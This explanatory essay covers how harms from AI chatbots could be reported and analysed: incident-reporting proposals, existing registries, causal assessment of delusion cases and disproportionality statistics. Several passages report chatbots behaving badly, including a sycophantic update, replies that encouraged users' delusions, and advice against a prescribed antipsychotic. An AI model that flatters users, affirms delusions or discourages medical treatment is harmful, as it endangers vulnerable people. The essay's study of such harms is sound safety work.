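The most developed American proposal is in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025), which compares 11 US reporting systems covering drugs, vaccines, aviation, cars, cybersecurity and AI, and reviews 21 studies of how well such systems work. Under the proposal, AI developers would have to report a short list of severe events and could report less serious problems voluntarily. Everyone else could also report voluntarily. The law would protect those who report honestly.

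They would start with a narrow list, as the California report also recommended. Their examples of severe events include safety-critical failures, malicious behaviour by an AI system and security breaches. A suicide after months of conversation does not fit these well, so a list for chatbots might instead cover deaths, suicide attempts, psychiatric admissions and serious violence, whenever the company receives a credible claim that its product contributed.

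The exact wording of a reporting law would matter a great deal. Wei and Heim note that some US state laws on data breaches exempted encrypted data, so companies did not report breaches in which thieves had also taken the encryption key. A chatbot law that covered only deaths "caused by" the product would have a similar loophole, because a company could almost always argue that the cause was unproven. A duty to report that begins when the company receives a credible claim would leave less room for this argument.

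Deadlines can be short if the first report is brief. Wei and Heim suggest that a company could notify the authorities soon after discovering a serious incident and add the details once it has investigated. For a chatbot, the first notice might contain only the four elements. The company would then have time to retrieve the conversation, find out which version was running and get any permission it needed.

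Legal protection is the most contentious part of the proposal. It is modelled on aviation's voluntary Aviation Safety Reporting System. According to Gailmard and colleagues, that system protects pilots who report a mistake from civil liability and from penalties such as licence suspension. NASA runs it for the aviation regulator, so pilots do not have to report their mistakes to the agency that could punish them. The system has received more than two million reports.

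Gailmard and colleagues suggest that an AI company could likewise escape punitive enforcement if it reports promptly and has not been wilfully negligent. The company holds the conversations, and it has a good reason not to look for harm if every harm it finds becomes evidence against it. The objection is that a chatbot company, unlike a pilot, profits from the product, and the family of someone who has died may need a lawsuit to find out what happened. US drug rules offer a milder protection, in that filing a report is not an admission that the drug caused the harm. That seems a better starting point for chatbots, since it removes one reason not to report without blocking anyone's legal claim.

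Wei and Heim are also less optimistic about copying aviation. They examined nine industries and found that few systems both help an industry learn and hold companies to account, because the threat of a fine discourages candour. They suggest that separate systems may be necessary. They also describe an attempt to reproduce the aviation system for American railways, which only 23 of about 800 companies joined. AI companies compete fiercely and share little technical information, so a purely voluntary system for them could easily have low participation too.

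Requiring companies to report also suits how consumers behave. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who reported a product problem told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer, and only 10% told a public authority. A chatbot company is often both provider and manufacturer. Most users would probably complain to OpenAI or Google before writing to a regulator, so the company should be required to pass serious complaints on to the regulator.

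### Small complaints that add up

A list of severe events would miss a chatbot that became slightly worse for millions of people. Dai and colleagues address this with "aggregated individual reporting", in which anyone affected by a particular AI system could report a bad experience, even if it caused no injury. The organisation running the scheme would combine the reports continuously and decide in advance what pattern would lead to action.

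After OpenAI's April 2025 update, a single post showing a flattering chatbot reply was an anecdote, but many similar posts within days gave the company good reason to suspect the update. In a formal reporting scheme, users would submit transcripts and comments, software would group similar submissions, and a sudden cluster could lead the company to restore the previous version.

Social media did this job in April, but Dai and colleagues think that was partly luck, because absurd flattery is funny and easy to share. Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives with "spiritual delusions" that had developed over weeks of chatbot use. Those accounts led to magazine features but no comparable corrective action. The underlying problem was harder to fix, but Dai and colleagues speculate that the format also mattered, because Reddit posts and magazine features present individual stories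 rather than a pattern.

Combining reports can also show who is at risk. Doctors noticed heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination in individual patients, and later analysis of reports to the US vaccine database helped show that the risk was concentrated in younger men. Analysts could check whether adverse events among chatbot users are similarly concentrated, for example in people who use chatbots at night.

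The two proposals would work best together. Gailmard and colleagues' system would give investigators a manageable number of serious cases to examine one by one, while Dai and colleagues' system would detect changes in behaviour that no single report could establish. The same staff could not do both jobs by hand because there would be too many reports. If 1 in 10,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users filed a report each week, that would be 90,000 a week, or about 4.7 million a year. The FDA was recently processing about 6 million a year for all the products it monitors.

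Dai and colleagues leave open who should run such a scheme. The company knows exactly when it changed the model and can reverse the change, but it can also ignore the results or keep them private. A charity or regulator is more independent but has much less information, and several such charity-run projects have closed. The company could collect the reports and send copies to an outside body. Dai and colleagues know of no public scheme for AI that meets their definition and is in mainstream use.

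### Where reports go now

Someone who wants to report a chatbot today has several options, but none is a complete system for reporting chatbot harms. The AI Incident Database is a public collection of harms and near misses involving AI. The Human Line Project, a support group, gathers accounts from people harmed by chatbots and from their families. ECRI, an American non-profit, investigates safety problems in healthcare. Britain's Yellow Card scheme takes reports on medicines and medical devices, including some software.

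| Registry | Who it is for | Main weakness for chatbot harms |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone | Mostly events already in the news |
| Human Line Project | Users and their families | Few people know about it |
| ECRI's network | Healthcare organisations and staff | Concerned with AI in patient care |
| Yellow Card | Patients, the public and professionals | General-purpose chatbots are mostly not medical devices |

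Reiter (2026), in *AI in Healthcare*, describes the AI Incident Database as much larger than the Human Line Project's collection but less carefully edited. He thinks published case reports are probably more accurate than either. Coverage is uneven because no government requires reports to these databases and most people have never heard of them.

It is also hard to decide what counts as an incident in a registry that relies on the news. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that searches the world's media for AI incidents. One entry, OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), concerns a study of 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients. This appears to be the search of clinical notes that found 38 patients with apparently harmful chatbot use. The monitor counts news of the study as one incident, as it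 would a single death. It also describes chatbot use as having "directly led" to harm, a stronger claim than clinical notes can support.

ECRI has run a free, confidential network for reporting problems with medical technology since 1972. In August 2026 it widened the network to cover errors, malfunctions and near misses involving AI (Pennic, 2026, *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions*). ECRI's experts investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. If the problem could affect others, they alert manufacturers, healthcare providers and regulators.

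ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety and compliance. In the past year, 31% had come across an AI output that they thought was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. The unsure group is the most relevant to reporting, because people who cannot tell whether an error occurred will not report one. The new reporting route is mainly for tools that hospitals and clinics use. A psychiatrist could perhaps use it to report that a patient became delusional while talking to ChatGPT at home, but it was not set up for the patient's mother to file that report.

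She can report to the Yellow Card scheme, which defines adverse incidents broadly enough to include events that "almost caused" an injury, according to Pulse. MHRA's *Report on Adverse Event (AE) reporting in digital mental health technologies (DMHTs)* (2025) gives therapy chatbots that enable suicidal thoughts or delusions as an example of what manufacturers should report. But the manufacturer's duty applies to medical devices. The guidance for the public, as summarised in NCPS's *MHRA issues new guidance for people using mental health apps and technologies*, also directs people to the scheme when a regulated product causes harm or distress. ChatGPT's makers offer it for general use, so a report about it may reach a regulator with little power to respond.

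The scheme receives few reports even about products that clearly fall within its scope. HSJ (2026), a British magazine for health managers, found only five reports in a year about AI tools that transcribe medical appointments, although family doctors already use them widely. The magazine also searched the Yellow Card website for the 23 registered suppliers and found only three. The MHRA said people could have used a separate form, and added the other 20 after the magazine asked about them.

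A single point of contact would spare users from working out which regulator is responsible. Wei and Heim describe a centre that the US Coast Guard runs, which takes reports of spills, railway accidents and other emergencies and forwards each one to the right agency. A similar centre for AI could send reports of bad drug recommendations to the FDA and reports of fraud to the consumer protection agency. It would still need an agency to take reports of delusions.

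### Lessons from AI medical devices

The United States already requires reporting for some uses of AI. Gailmard and colleagues note that developers of automated driving systems must send accident data to the road safety regulator within a day. Makers of medical devices must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, which had authorised about 950 devices that use AI by August 2024. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 823 of them to 943 adverse event reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports, or 63%. They aren't necessarily the most dangerous, because their makers may have been the most conscientious about reporting and the database does not record how many people used each device.

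None of the reports gave the location of the event. 32% had no date, compared with about 22% for medical devices in general, and 30% did not give the reporter's occupation, compared with about 13%. Manufacturers sometimes tried to learn more but failed because the user did not reply or refused to help. A chatbot company could avoid some of these gaps by having the software record the date and version.

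The categories were unreliable too. Only two reports were coded as deaths, and in both the reporter thought the death was unrelated to the device. One report classed an event as an injury after a heart test wrongly cleared a patient, but the manufacturer later found that a human analyst had made the mistake. Some reported malfunctions were user errors, such as using an expired test strip.

These examples show why a report should record an outcome separately from the reporter's opinion about its cause. A user's death should stay in the database as an adverse event whatever its cause, even if an assessor later disagrees with the reporter about what that cause was.

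Babic and colleagues also point out that some faults cannot appear in an individual report. Suppose a device gives 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, and only 30 of them have it. The device is badly wrong, but no single healthy patient can prove it, because about 20 of the 100 should be healthy even if the device is right. Similarly, one instance of a chatbot agreeing with a user may be reasonable, and sycophancy appears only when the chatbot agrees with nearly everyone. This is a good reason to combine reports, and to test the product as well as wait for complaints.

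### Judging cause in one case

Once a report is complete, an assessor has to judge whether the product contributed. Ms. A's case is unusually informative because she became ill twice and her doctors had her chat logs.

She began using GPT-4o after about 36 hours without proper sleep, while taking a prescribed stimulant. Over another sleepless night, she became convinced that her brother had left a digital version of himself for her to find. She entered hospital a few hours later. Her doctors withheld the stimulant, gradually reduced her antidepressant and tried several antipsychotic drugs, and the delusions disappeared.

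After she went home, her psychiatrist stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant and the antidepressant. She also started using ChatGPT again. Three months later, after losing sleep while travelling, she again believed she was in touch with her brother, and returned to hospital.

The Naranjo scale, which drug researchers have used since 1981, turns such a history into a score with ten questions about matters such as timing, recovery and other causes. A total of 9 or more means the drug was a "definite" cause, 5 to 8 a "probable" one, 1 to 4 a "possible" one, and 0 or less a "doubtful" one. The table applies the scale to Ms. A twice, first giving no credit for ambiguous evidence and then full credit.

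| Question | Cautious score | Generous score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are there conclusive earlier reports? | 0 | 0 | Earlier accounts are suggestive only |
| Did the event follow exposure? | +2 | +2 | Her conviction grew during the conversations |
| Did she improve after stopping? | 0 | +1 | She did, but treatment changed at the same time |
| Did it return on resuming? | 0 | +2 | It did, but so did the stimulant and the lost sleep |
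| Could other causes explain it? | −1 | −1 | Sleep loss, the stimulant and a mood disorder could |
| Did objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | +1 | Doctors observed the psychosis in hospital |
| Four questions on placebo, blood levels, dose and earlier reactions | 0 | 0 | Not applicable or not known |
| **Total** | **2: possible** | **5: probable** | |

The cautious score is more convincing. Recovery after stopping a drug is good evidence when little else changes, but almost everything changed for Ms. A. The relapse has the same problem. Even the product was different, because her account had switched automatically from GPT-4o to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Pierre and colleagues say that the second set of delusions arose largely without encouragement from the chatbot, and accept that this supports the view that the chatbot's role was coincidental.

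The timing is also less certain than a score of +2 implies. Ms. A herself asked about an AI version of her brother that she was "supposed to find". If that was already a delusion, the illness had begun before the chatbot encouraged it. Scoring the timing question as unknown would reduce the cautious total to 0, or "doubtful".

The World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre use six categories instead of a score, and these give a similar answer. Ms. A's case fits "possible," which requires reasonable timing and allows for another explanation. Other causes are not unlikely enough in her case for it to qualify as "probable."

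"Possible" covers cases in which the product contributed to the reaction, and neither a drug nor a chatbot has to be the sole cause. Sleep loss and a stimulant may have made Ms. A vulnerable, and the chatbot may have given the delusion its content and strength. Amandeep Jutla, a Columbia University psychiatrist quoted in Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma a woman experienced delusions of communicating with her dead brother*, thought the chatbot was unlikely to be the sole cause.

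Other published cases have similar difficulties. The man whose delusions a chatbot corroborated had taken a large dose of magic mushrooms with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, and his doctors consider the drugs the likelier cause. The 13-year-old had a fever and fluctuating confusion, which can indicate a physical illness. The 19-year-old improved as he used his chatbot less, but he had also started a long-acting injection that he could not skip. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* describes a 30-year-old software developer whose case has fewer competing explanations, because she had no psychiatric history and did not misuse drugs. But she had insomnia and several sources of stress, and a first psychotic episode can occur without an obvious trigger.

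Causation may be easier to judge if the assessor asks about a smaller event. It is hard to know whether a chatbot caused the mania of the man who had taken mushrooms. But his transcript contains advice against taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic his doctors had prescribed, and he cited a chatbot's advice when he refused the drug. "Refused treatment" would therefore be a better-supported entry than "mania", and the company could also try to address it.

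### What a transcript adds

A full transcript shows who raised an idea first. Ms. A's log shows that she introduced the story about her brother, pressed for more and encouraged the chatbot to use "magical realism energy", though her account alone might suggest that the chatbot had invented the story. The chatbot initially warned her that it could not replace her brother, but later told her that tools for "digital resurrection" were emerging and that she was "at the edge of something".

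The same conversation could make the chatbot look responsible or reckless, depending on which screenshots a report includes. In the man's transcript, ChatGPT told him to get enough sleep and not to leave his job without a plan, but it also told him that his brain was "finally unboxed" and played down the possibility of mania. An assessor needs to see the warnings as well as the worst lines, and should check whether the warnings stopped as the conversation went on.

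The exact words also make it possible to compare products. After he recovered, the man gave the same prompt to a different model, which suggested that he talk to a doctor. This is evidence that a safer answer was possible, but it isn't a fair test of the two models, because he sent a single prompt in a new chat, without the long conversation that preceded the original reply.

A transcript may not show what happened away from the screen, such as whether the user had stopped sleeping, taken drugs or quarrelled with his family. It rarely shows how he read a reply, since people often type nothing when they are moved or persuaded. It also cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot. Ms. A might have found a medium, a website or a pattern in her brother's old emails instead.

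Pierre and colleagues still conclude that the chatbot had a "facilitating or mediating role", unlike a television that a patient believes is sending messages. The log justifies that distinction because it shows that the chatbot replied to the patient, which a television does not do. The log also shows where the chatbot's replies fall in the sequence of events, but not how much difference they made.

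### Missing reports, duplicates and sudden surges

Under-reporting is the largest problem. Humphreys, Gill and Ahmad (2025, *Digital Mental Health Technology*) held focus groups and interviews for the MHRA with 200 people, including users of mental health apps, teenagers and professionals. Few users had heard of the Yellow Card scheme, and nobody, including the professionals, mentioned it unprompted as a way to report harm from an app. Most users said they would not report a harm even if they recognised it, because they would not know how, expected it to make no difference, or thought reporting would be too hard while they were unwell.

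Filing a Yellow Card also brings the sender no treatment, compensation or apology. Humphreys and colleagues compare it to giving blood, and that kind of altruism is a lot to expect of someone who has just left a psychiatric ward.

The participants wanted a short explanation of the risks when they first opened an app, and occasional messages asking whether it was helping or causing problems. A strongly negative answer could lead to the Yellow Card form. They also preferred one channel for praise and complaints, so they would not have to decide whether a bad experience counted as an "adverse event". These discussions were about mental health apps, and people do not always do what they tell a researcher they would, but chatbot developers could easily adopt all of these ideas.

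A button inside the chatbot would still miss people who have died, closed their accounts or come to trust the chatbot completely. Relatives need a public form that doesn't require account access. Clinicians could report cases they discover by asking about chatbot use. Most participants said they would tell a professional who had recommended an app, but usually no professional has recommended ChatGPT. Replying to people who file reports, as ECRI does, might also persuade more of them that reporting is worthwhile.

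More reporting routes will produce more duplicate reports. A user, her mother and her psychiatrist might all report the same episode, and a lawyer or journalist might add another version. Ms. A's case has appeared in a medical journal, on a university website and in the science press, so a registry that collected public accounts could easily count her three times.

Everyone involved could quote the company's reference number, which would let staff match some reports of the same event. For reports without the number, staff would have to compare the person's age, the dates, the product and the event. They should merge matching reports and keep the details from each, because a mother may know when her daughter stopped sleeping, while the psychiatrist knows what medicines she was taking. Wei and Heim describe a study of aircraft collisions with wildlife in which air traffic staff supplied 7%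 of the reports and added information to another 7% that others had filed.

Surges in reports after publicity are harder to deal with because some of the reports can be genuine. A documentary about chatbots and delusions would prompt some people to report old cases, others to recognise a current one, and a few to invent one. Dai and colleagues also warn about organised campaigns, like those that flood a film or game with hostile reviews.

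The date of the event helps separate old cases from new ones. Suppose a registry usually receives 40 reports a month about events from that month. After the documentary it receives 200, but 150 of them describe events from earlier years. The other 50 are 10 more than usual, which greater awareness could explain. Without event dates, the surge would look like a fivefold increase in harm. Almost a third of the AI device reports had no event date.

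It also helps to ask people why they filed a report and to check whether the company had just changed the model. Companies often release an update to some users before others. If reports rose only among those who had received it, the documentary would be unlikely to explain the rise, because both groups could have watched it. A registry could make that comparison only if each report included the model version.

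## Can comparing report counts show that one chatbot is riskier than others?

Raw report counts cannot show that one chatbot is riskier than others. The Human Line Project gathered 185 usable accounts of harm between August 2025 and February 2026. According to *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use*, 126 named ChatGPT and 7 named Claude. ChatGPT has far more users, so this 18-fold difference is weak evidence about which is more dangerous. The form for relatives and friends also had checkboxes for ChatGPT, Replika, Character.AI and JanitorAI, while anyone reporting Claude had to type its name.

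The mix of products reported depended on who filled in the form. Among people who reported harm to themselves, 58% named ChatGPT and 14% named Character.AI. Among relatives, partners and friends, the figures were 79% and 2%.

Counts of AI incidents have the same weaknesses as counts of drug reports, as Abraham, Chen and colleagues explain in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) makes the same point about the OECD's incident monitor. Drug regulators partly compensate for the missing denominator by looking for disproportionality, where a harm makes up a larger share of one product's reports than of other products' reports.

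### The two-by-two table

Suppose a registry holds 10,000 reports about chatbots. All the numbers here are invented.

| | Delusions | Other harms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 40 (*a*) | 460 (*b*) | 500 |
| All other chatbots | 190 (*c*) | 9,310 (*d*) | 9,500 |
| Total | 230 | 9,770 | 10,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the share of A's reports that describe delusions by the same share for the other chatbots:

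PRR = [*a* / (*a* + *b*)] ÷ [*c* / (*c* + *d*)] = 8% ÷ 2% = 4.0

This works without a denominator because A's other reports act as a rough substitute for one. If A had ten times as many users, it would get about ten times as many reports of delusions and of everything else, so the 8% would not change. It also would not change if A's users were simply more likely to complain. But the substitute is reliable only if whatever raises or lowers reporting does so equally for all harms.

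The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses odds instead of shares:

ROR = (*a* / *b*) ÷ (*c* / *d*) = (40 × 9,310) ÷ (460 × 190) ≈ 4.3

It is close to the PRR when the harm makes up a small share of reports. Its 95% confidence interval is:

exp[ln(ROR) ± 1.96 × √(1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c* + 1/*d*)]

For A, the interval runs from about 3.0 to 6.1. Most of the uncertainty comes from the smallest cell, the 40 reports of delusions on A, so collecting thousands more reports about other chatbots would hardly narrow the interval. The interval accounts only for chance variation, not for biased reporting.

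The information component (IC) compares the observed number of reports with the number expected if there were no link between the chatbot and the harm. Chatbot A has 5% of all reports, so it would be expected to have 5% of the 230 reports of delusions, or 11.5. It has 40, about 3.5 times as many. The IC is the base-2 logarithm of that ratio, about 1.8. An IC of 0 means that the count is as expected, and each additional unit means that the ratio doubles.

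Ratios of this kind are unreliable when the counts are small. *Advances in Ontology-Based Mining of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2025) compares one report where 0.001 were expected with 100 reports where 0.1 were expected. Both ratios are 1,000, but the first rests on a single report. Analysts deal with this through shrinkage, which pulls a ratio towards 1 when it rests on little evidence. A simple method, used in *Safety of SGLT2 Inhibitors*, a study of diabetes drugs, adds 0.5 to both the observed and expected numbers. The two ratios become about 3 and 168. Chatbot A has enough reports that its IC stays at about 1.8.

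A more complex measure, the empirical Bayes geometric mean (EBGM), uses the whole table of products and harms to estimate how much ratios usually vary, then shrinks each ratio based on that estimate. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual thresholds for all four measures.

| Measure | Usual threshold for a signal | Chatbot A |
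|---|---|---|
| PRR | At least 2, with a chi-square of at least 4 and at least 3 reports | 4.0, chi-square about 73, 40 reports |
| ROR | Lower 95% limit above 1, with at least 3 reports | Lower limit 3.0, 40 reports |
| IC | Lower 95% limit above 0 | Lower limit 1.2 |
| EBGM | Lower 90% limit of at least 2 | Needs figures for each chatbot and harm |

Chi-square measures how far the four counts differ from what chance alone would likely produce. These thresholds are conventions. *Pharmacovigilance profiles of three generations of mineralocorticoid receptor antagonists* counted a signal only when a drug met the threshold on all four measures, and *Real-world pharmacovigilance of drug-related bone metabolism disorders* raised the PRR threshold to 3.

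Testing many combinations also produces false signals by chance. With 10 chatbots and 30 harms, there are 300 combinations. If each harmless combination has a 2.5% chance of passing the threshold, we would expect about seven or eight false signals. Chatbot A exceeds the threshold by too much for chance to be a likely explanation. But a PRR of 4 does not mean that A's users are four times as likely to become delusional.

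### Where the ratios fail

The next table shows how the ratios change when the invented registry changes. The last column gives the number of delusion reports for A divided by the number expected.

| Situation | A: delusions / all reports | Others: delusions / all reports | PRR | Observed ÷ expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 40 / 500 | 190 / 9,500 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| A supplies most of the reports | 720 / 9,000 | 20 / 1,000 | 4.0 | 1.08 |
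| Other chatbots share the harm | 40 / 500 | 760 / 9,500 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| A lawsuit triples reports of delusions on A, from 10 to 30 | 30 / 520 | 190 / 9,500 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| A's other complaints halve | 40 / 270 | 190 / 9,500 | 7.4 | 6.3 |

When A supplies 9,000 of the 10,000 reports, the PRR is still 4.0, because delusions make up 8% of A's reports and 2% of the others. But A's own reports now largely determine the expected number, which rises to 666, close to the 720 observed. The IC falls to about 0.11, and its lower limit drops just below zero. An analyst would therefore see a strong signal with the ROR but none with the IC.

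More data would not fix this, because a product with 90% of all reports can never have more than 1.11 times its expected number of delusion reports (1 ÷ 0.9), even if it accounts for all of them. ChatGPT has 68% of the Human Line Project's reports, so its limit there would be about 1.5. The EBGM also compares observed with expected numbers, so ChatGPT could hardly reach the usual threshold of 2 in a registry where it has that share.

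A dominant chatbot can also hide a problem with a small one, an effect drug researchers call masking. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 reports that do not concern A are about chatbot C, and 6 of those 100 describe delusions. C's PRR for delusions is 0.8 when the analyst compares it with all other chatbots, but 3.9 when the analyst leaves A out of the comparison.

Masking can be severe. *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis*, a study of bone death in FAERS, the older US database, included 34 drugs that should have had no link to the condition. Their median ROR should have been near 1 but was 0.16, because a few other groups of drugs, including an HIV drug involved in litigation, supplied so many of the cases. Removing the reports on those groups raised the median only to 0.44. *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations* notes that important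 masking is uncommon in large drug databases and mainly affects rarely reported events. A chatbot registry would be much more vulnerable to masking, because it would cover perhaps a dozen products and most of its reports would concern ChatGPT.

Shared harms are a more basic problem. In the third row of the table, A's own reports are the same as in the original example, but the signal disappears because delusions now make up 8% of every chatbot's reports. A drug database contains thousands of unrelated products, so a harm common to one class of drugs can still stand out. A registry that covers only chatbots has no unrelated products to compare them with. Chatbots tend to be sycophantic, and many apps run on the same few models, so nearly all of them may share some of the most important harms, and a PRR of 1 is therefore no evidence that a chatbot is safe.

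A lawsuit can create a false signal, but only if it changes the mix of reports. Suppose that delusions make up 2% of reports for chatbot A and for every other chatbot. If publicity triples all reports on A, the share stays at 2% and the PRR stays at 1. But if a lawsuit over delusions triples only A's reports of delusions, from 10 to 30, the PRR rises to 2.9 even though the chatbot has not changed. The ROR is 3.0, with an interval from about 2.0 to 4.5, and the IC also passes its threshold.

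*Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* lists legal cases among the influences that can bias reporting in this way. Cutroneo and colleagues suggest tracking the ratio over time to see whether it jumped after the publicity. They add that recent studies have found such publicity less important for drug signals than people once thought. Publicity about one product can also affect reporting on similar ones. After the cholesterol drug cerivastatin left the market because of muscle damage, people reported more muscle damage with other statins too. A lawsuit against one chatbot might likewise prompt reports about all chatbots, leaving the ratios largely unchanged.

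The last row of the table shows that improving a product can raise its PRR. If A becomes more accurate and its other complaints fall by half, delusions make up a larger share of what remains, and the PRR rises from 4.0 to 7.4. A company could also lower its ratio by encouraging people to report trivial faults.

Inconsistent coding usually pushes the ratio towards 1. Two clinicians independently judged whether each account in the Human Line Project's data described delusions. They agreed in only 71% of cases, and a third clinician settled the rest. Suppose coders in the original example wrongly label as delusions 5% of the reports that don't describe them. The share of reports labelled as delusions rises to 12.6% for A and 6.9% for the other chatbots, so the PRR falls from 4.0 to 1.8, below the usual threshold.

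Cutroneo and colleagues advise against using disproportionality to compare the safety of different drugs. A fair comparison would need evidence that the drugs had equal overall reporting rates and that people did not report particular harms selectively. Nobody has that evidence for chatbots. A high ratio is a reason to read the reports on A and investigate further, but it cannot support ranking chatbots by safety.

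Often nobody investigates. In *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021*, Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja (2024) looked for follow-up studies of 56 suspected new reactions that researchers had published based on these measures, and found none that confirmed a reaction. Hardly anyone had checked, so many of the reactions may still be genuine. Loke and colleagues also describe a comparison of 125 adverse effects in which RORs correlated only weakly with the results of systematic reviews, so the size of a ratio is a poor guide to the size of a risk.

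### Choosing what to compare with

Comparing similar products can remove some of these problems. People with diabetes have a higher risk of pancreatitis whatever drugs they take, so a diabetes drug may appear to cause pancreatitis when compared with all other drugs but not when compared with other diabetes drugs. *Reducing the noise in signal detection of adverse drug reactions* tested comparing each drug only with others from the same area of medicine. A companion chatbot may similarly attract people who are already lonely or unwell, which is a reason to compare it with other companion chatbots.

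The restriction can also hide a real harm. Cutroneo and colleagues give the example of a cancer drug that damages the heart. The signal may disappear if the drug is compared only with other cancer drugs, because many of them damage the heart too. They recommend comparing against the whole database first, then trying narrower comparisons chosen in advance.

For chatbots, the main options are these.

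| Compare with | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier version of the same model | Harm from an update | Publicity and the number of users also change over time |
| The same chatbot with a feature off, such as memory | Harm from that feature | Heavy users may be more likely to turn it on |
| Other users of the same chatbot | Which users are most at risk | Some groups report more readily than others |
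| Other consumer technology, such as social media | Harm that all chatbots share | It needs a registry that collects similar reports on both |

Comparing versions of the same chatbot is probably the most useful, because the company, the reporting form and most of the users stay the same. It would be worth doing because most of the 86 Human Line Project reports that dated the start of the harm put it between April and September 2025, and OpenAI changed ChatGPT that April. It released an unusually sycophantic update and also let ChatGPT draw on earlier chats.

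The timing is suggestive, but OpenAI withdrew the update after about a week, so it is unlikely to explain six months of cases on its own. The number of users was also growing, and the survey opened in August 2025, when people could easily recall events from that spring and summer. If each report had recorded the model version and whether memory was on, analysts could at least have compared the share of delusions among reports with and without each change.

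A harm that all chatbots share can be detected only by comparing them with other kinds of products. Suppose that 800 of 10,000 chatbot reports describe delusions, as in the third row of the earlier table, and that 100 of 10,000 reports in a similar registry for social media do. The PRR for chatbots as a group is then 8, although no single chatbot stood out from the rest. Some of that difference might still come from news coverage that has led people to associate chatbots with delusions.

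Medicines would be a poor comparison group for chatbots, even if the same database held reports on both. *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty, 2026) notes that some combinations of product and harm are impossible, such as an injection-site reaction from a drug taken by mouth. A chatbot cannot directly cause most of the rashes and stomach upsets that people report with medicines. Psychiatric harms would therefore make up a much larger share of chatbot reports than of medicine reports, and nearly all of these harms would look disproportionately common with chatbots.

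### Attempts to compare chatbots

No published study appears to have calculated a PRR, ROR or IC from reports of harm by chatbots. The closest is *Towards Trustworthy AI* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025), which compared complaints about seven families of models posted on Reddit between November 2022 and June 2025. It used a language model to sort the complaints in 4,438 posts and 48,797 comments into seven categories, including reliability, privacy and safety. The language model chose the right category for 87% of 200 test entries.

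Li and colleagues then compared the number of each chatbot's complaints in each category with the number expected if all the chatbots had the same mix of complaints. They reported the differences as residuals, scaled so that values beyond about 2 in either direction would be unusual by chance. ChatGPT had far more safety complaints than expected, with a residual of 9.7. Gemini had fewer than expected (−5.2), and Claude was close to the expected number (−1.1). Claude's clearest excess was in security and resilience, a category that included complaints about service interruptions.

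This is effectively a disproportionality analysis, and it has the same weaknesses. Qwen, an open-weight model family from Alibaba, had a residual of −5.5 for safety, but reliability complaints made up so much of its total that the other categories could only have small shares. The residuals also grow with the number of complaints. Four times as many complaints in the same proportions would double every residual, so ChatGPT's 9.7 does not measure how unsafe it is.

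The safety category is also too broad to be a good measure of psychiatric harm. It includes emotional dependence and encouragement of bad behaviour, but also advice to turn off a security feature on a website. Li and colleagues describe their results as directional, not causal. A sensible next step would be to read ChatGPT's safety complaints and separately count those that describe delusions, suicidal thoughts or dependence.

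### Testing whether some users are over-represented

A registry can compare groups of users within one product instead of comparing products. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for finding groups who suffer disproportionate harm from a single system. The test compares a group's share of the reports with its share of all users, so the registry has to know the make-up of the user population. For a chatbot, most of that information would have to come from the company.

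Suppose that people under 25 make up 20% of a chatbot's users but 50% of its reports of delusions. They are over-represented by a factor of 2.5. That factor is the product of two others:

over-representation = relative risk × relative reporting

Relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. Relative reporting is the number of reports the group sends per harm, divided by the average number. If under-25s send the average number of reports per harm, their risk is 2.5 times the average. If they send twice as many, their risk is only 1.25 times the average, and if they send 2.5 times as many, their risk is average.

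Reports alone cannot distinguish a higher risk from a greater tendency to report, so the registry has to assume a limit on how much reporting varies. One of Dai and colleagues' examples assumes that no group reports more than 1.25 times as readily as the average. If a group is over-represented by a factor of at least 1.75, its risk must then be at least 1.4 times the average (1.75 ÷ 1.25). This holds even if some reports are false, as long as they don't push the group past the limit.

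The basic version of the test also assumes that reports arrive independently and that the mix of people reporting stays the same. A documentary popular with students would change that mix, although Dai and colleagues say their approach can be adapted to changing conditions. They also define the groups in advance, so if a registry recorded only age and sex, the test could not show that the people at risk were those who used the chatbot at night.

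A registry would want to run the test after every new report, but an ordinary test with a 5% false-alarm rate has that rate only if the analyst runs it once. If the analyst runs it 50 times at evenly spaced points as the data grow, the chance of at least one false alarm is about one in three. Dai and colleagues therefore use sequential tests, which keep the total chance of a false alarm below a chosen limit however often the analyst runs them.

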